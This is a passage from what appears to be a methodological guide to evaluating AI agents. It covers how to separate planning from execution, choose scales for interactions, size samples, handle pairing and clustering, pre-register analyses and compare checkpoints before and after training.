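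Successor A's planning didn't change, but an oracle plan seems to help it much more than it helps the original agent. The plan raises A's completion rate by 36 points (54% to 90%) and the original agent's by 20 points (30% to 50%). The interaction remains on the log-odds scale, where the gains are 2.04 for A and 0.85 for the original agent. But the oracle plan multiplies both completion rates by 1.67, so there is no interaction in the ratios. Ratios are the right scale for the split because it treats the completion rate as a product of two probabilities.

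Ceiling effects cause a similar problem. Suppose reasoning quadruples the odds of success on every task. Success rises from 50% to 80% on lookahead tasks, but only from 90% to 97.3% on control tasks, which have little room to improve. A gain of 30 points compared with 7 looks like strong evidence about planning, even though the effect on the odds is identical.

The direction of an interaction can even reverse when the scale changes. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan simulated a company where a mentoring programme reduced the share of remote workers who quit from 4.5% to 1.1%, and the share of on-site workers who quit from 46.0% to 32.1%. The effect was larger for on-site workers in percentage points, but larger for remote workers in log-odds. They recommend explaining the choice of scale and also reporting the results on other defensible scales.

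Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2012) explain that an interaction remains under every change of scale only if it crosses over. An oracle plan might produce a crossover by raising success on lookahead tasks and lowering it on control tasks. When no crossover is likely, the evaluator can try to give both kinds of task the same starting success rate. If reasoning then raises one from 50% to 80% and the other from 50% to 60%, the first gain is larger on any scale that ranks 80% above 60%. Adding doors to the control tasks can lower their starting rate, but it also makes them longer, so the evaluator should also report the comparison at equal length.

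### How many runs the experiment needs

Suppose the evaluator wants to detect a 10-point difference between two conditions with success rates near 50%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm, which correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96 on the normal curve. One pass-or-fail run has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so each condition needs

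*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.10² ≈ 390 independent runs

An interaction compares four cells, and the noise from all four adds up. Detecting a 10-point interaction in a two-by-two design therefore takes

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (4 × 0.25) / 0.10² ≈ 780 runs per cell

That is about 3,100 runs in total, four times as many as for the simple difference. Interactions are often smaller than the effects they modify, and detecting a 5-point interaction would quadruple the number again. Even with 780 runs per cell, all 12 cells would take about 9,400 runs, so it makes sense to use full-size samples only in the cells of the main comparison.

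The split into planning and execution is also imprecise. With 390 runs in each condition, the original agent's planning estimate of 60% has a 95% interval from about 50% to 72%. Detecting an improvement in planning from 60% to 70%, with execution at 50%, would take about 2,000 runs in each of four cells. If the evaluator can score the first choice directly, about 350 runs per agent are enough. Evaluators should therefore use the first choice as the main outcome wherever the task makes it visible, and fall back on the split for benchmarks that record only success.

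### Pairing and clustering

All these calculations assume independent runs. Comparing conditions on the same tasks, called pairing, can reduce the number of tasks needed because differences in difficulty partly cancel out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing whenever two models answer the same questions. The reduction depends on how strongly the two conditions' scores are correlated across tasks. If tasks' chances of success are spread evenly between 0% and 100% and have a correlation of 0.5 between the two conditions, pairing reduces the 390 tasks to about 330, with one run of each task per condition.

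Miller works through a similar example without randomness in the answers and says that pairing removes a third of the variance, but the covariance he gives implies that pairing removes half. By his formula, detecting a 3-point difference would then take about 730 questions, not the 969 he reports.

Pairing runs by random seed is unlikely to help much. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that repeated runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one example, two runs of the same model matched for 93 tokens, then one began "Let me search" and the other "Let me check", and only the second fixed the bug. Both runs used temperature 0, which is supposed to make a model's output repeatable. For one agent, that setting also reduced average success from 31.4% to 20.4%, so evaluators should keep the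 model's normal temperature and measure how much results vary between runs.

Repeating tasks is no substitute for having many of them, because runs on the same task tend to have the same result. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measures this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that comes from differences between tasks. If the tasks' chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the correlation is one third. Running each of 39 tasks ten times, for 390 runs in total, then provides about as much information on the average success rate as 98 independent runs.

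Ignoring clusters can make a result look far more certain than it is. Miller found that accounting for them tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. In the key task, all versions of a building, including both twins, belong to one cluster, so the evaluator should calculate uncertainty by resampling whole buildings. Since a program can easily generate new buildings, adding buildings is usually better than repeating runs.

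This also limits what repeated runs of a fixed benchmark can show. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and a 1-point improvement about 36. That many runs are enough to establish which agent does better on these 500 bugs, but not on bugs in general, because repetition doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of bugs.

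### Deciding the analysis in advance

Twelve cells make 66 pairs to compare. If no condition had any effect, about three comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level. With five outcomes and several scales, an evaluator who looks long enough will find something that resembles planning. The evaluator should therefore publish the main comparison, its outcome and scale, the number of runs, and the rules for excluding runs before the first run.

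Exclusion rules matter because some runs fail early. In the main comparison by Zhang and colleagues, 25 of the 265 pairs included a run that ended before the agent received its real or sham plan. They kept these runs in their assigned conditions. Excluding them changed the estimated benefit of real plans by only a third of a point. The choice could matter much more if one condition caused more early failures, because excluding those runs would hide part of its effect.

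The evaluator should also test the experiment itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method for comparing models that includes a null test, where both samples come from the same model, and positive controls, where the samples are known to differ. For the key task, a simple program that counts coins should show no planning. Another program could search every chain correctly but mistype 1% of the codes in a task with 50 doors. The split should give this second program a planning score near 100% and an execution score near 61%. If it doesn't, the evaluator needs to fix the experiment before testing a language model.

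### What each pattern of results means

These conclusions assume that the programs with known abilities passed, that the differences are larger than the noise, and that the agent can't find the right cupboard from surface cues:

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| The agent does well on control tasks and badly on lookahead tasks, and only the oracle plan closes the gap | Planning limits the agent at this depth |
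| The agent makes good first choices but often fails to finish, even with an oracle plan | Execution limits the agent |
| Sham and oracle plans help equally | The plan's content isn't responsible for the gain |
| An oracle plan raises completion equally on both kinds of task | The plan probably helps with memory or persistence |
| Reasoning improves first choices on lookahead tasks but not completion with an oracle plan | Reasoning helps the agent plan |
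| Reasoning multiplies completion by the same factor with and without an oracle plan, and first choices stay the same | Reasoning helps the agent execute |
| First choices are equally good with reasoning on and off | The agent doesn't need visible reasoning to plan at this depth |
| The agent does better without a plan than with an oracle plan | The oracle plan gets in the way, so the split is invalid |
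| Completion improves only in runs with a planted setback | Recovery has improved |
| The intervals include both no effect and a large one | None, until there are more runs |

The conclusion in the seventh row also requires the agent to get both twins right more often than guessing would.

### Comparing a model before and after training

The same design can show what long-horizon training changes. An evaluator can run checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from before and after the training on the same newly generated tasks, with the same budget and scaffold. Results like successor A's would mean that the training improved execution, and results like successor B's would mean that it improved planning.

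The timing of the second checkpoint may affect the answer. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) trained a model to simplify strings of symbols with known rules, so that a program could check every step. Reinforcement learning first made the model better at applying single rules. Later, the model began to combine several rules into one valid step, which let it solve the hardest problems within its output limit. An evaluator who took the second checkpoint before this change would have seen only better execution.

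*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar order, with reliable low-level steps first and more varied strategies later. This is weaker evidence about planning because it comes from how predictable different kinds of words became during training, and more varied planning language doesn't show that the model made better decisions. Both studies still support testing several checkpoints.

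The combined steps in the symbol task also complicate the comparison, because a model that has learned to treat a familiar mill and kiln as one machine can choose the right cupboard with less lookahead. The evaluator should therefore use machines that didn't appear in training. The evaluator should also check whether a larger output limit removes the later checkpoint's advantage. If it does, the earlier checkpoint may have done worse because it reached the limit.

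Training can also change how the model responds to the test. A checkpoint trained with supplied plans may follow an oracle plan more faithfully, even if it is no better at carrying out its own. Its completion rate with the oracle plan would rise, and the split would wrongly show worse planning. Comparing how often checkpoints complete the task after a correct first choice, with no plan supplied, would reveal this. To guard against under-elicitation, the evaluator should also repeat the main comparison in the training scaffold, without its planning component.

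Showing that planning stayed the same takes more data than many evaluators would expect. If successor A were the later checkpoint, both planning estimates would be 60%, but with 390 runs per cell, the 95% interval for the relative change would run from -19% to +23%. Narrowing it to about ±10% would take about 1,800 runs per cell. The evaluator should decide in advance how small a change counts as no change, because a small sample could give a non-significant result even if planning had usefully improved.
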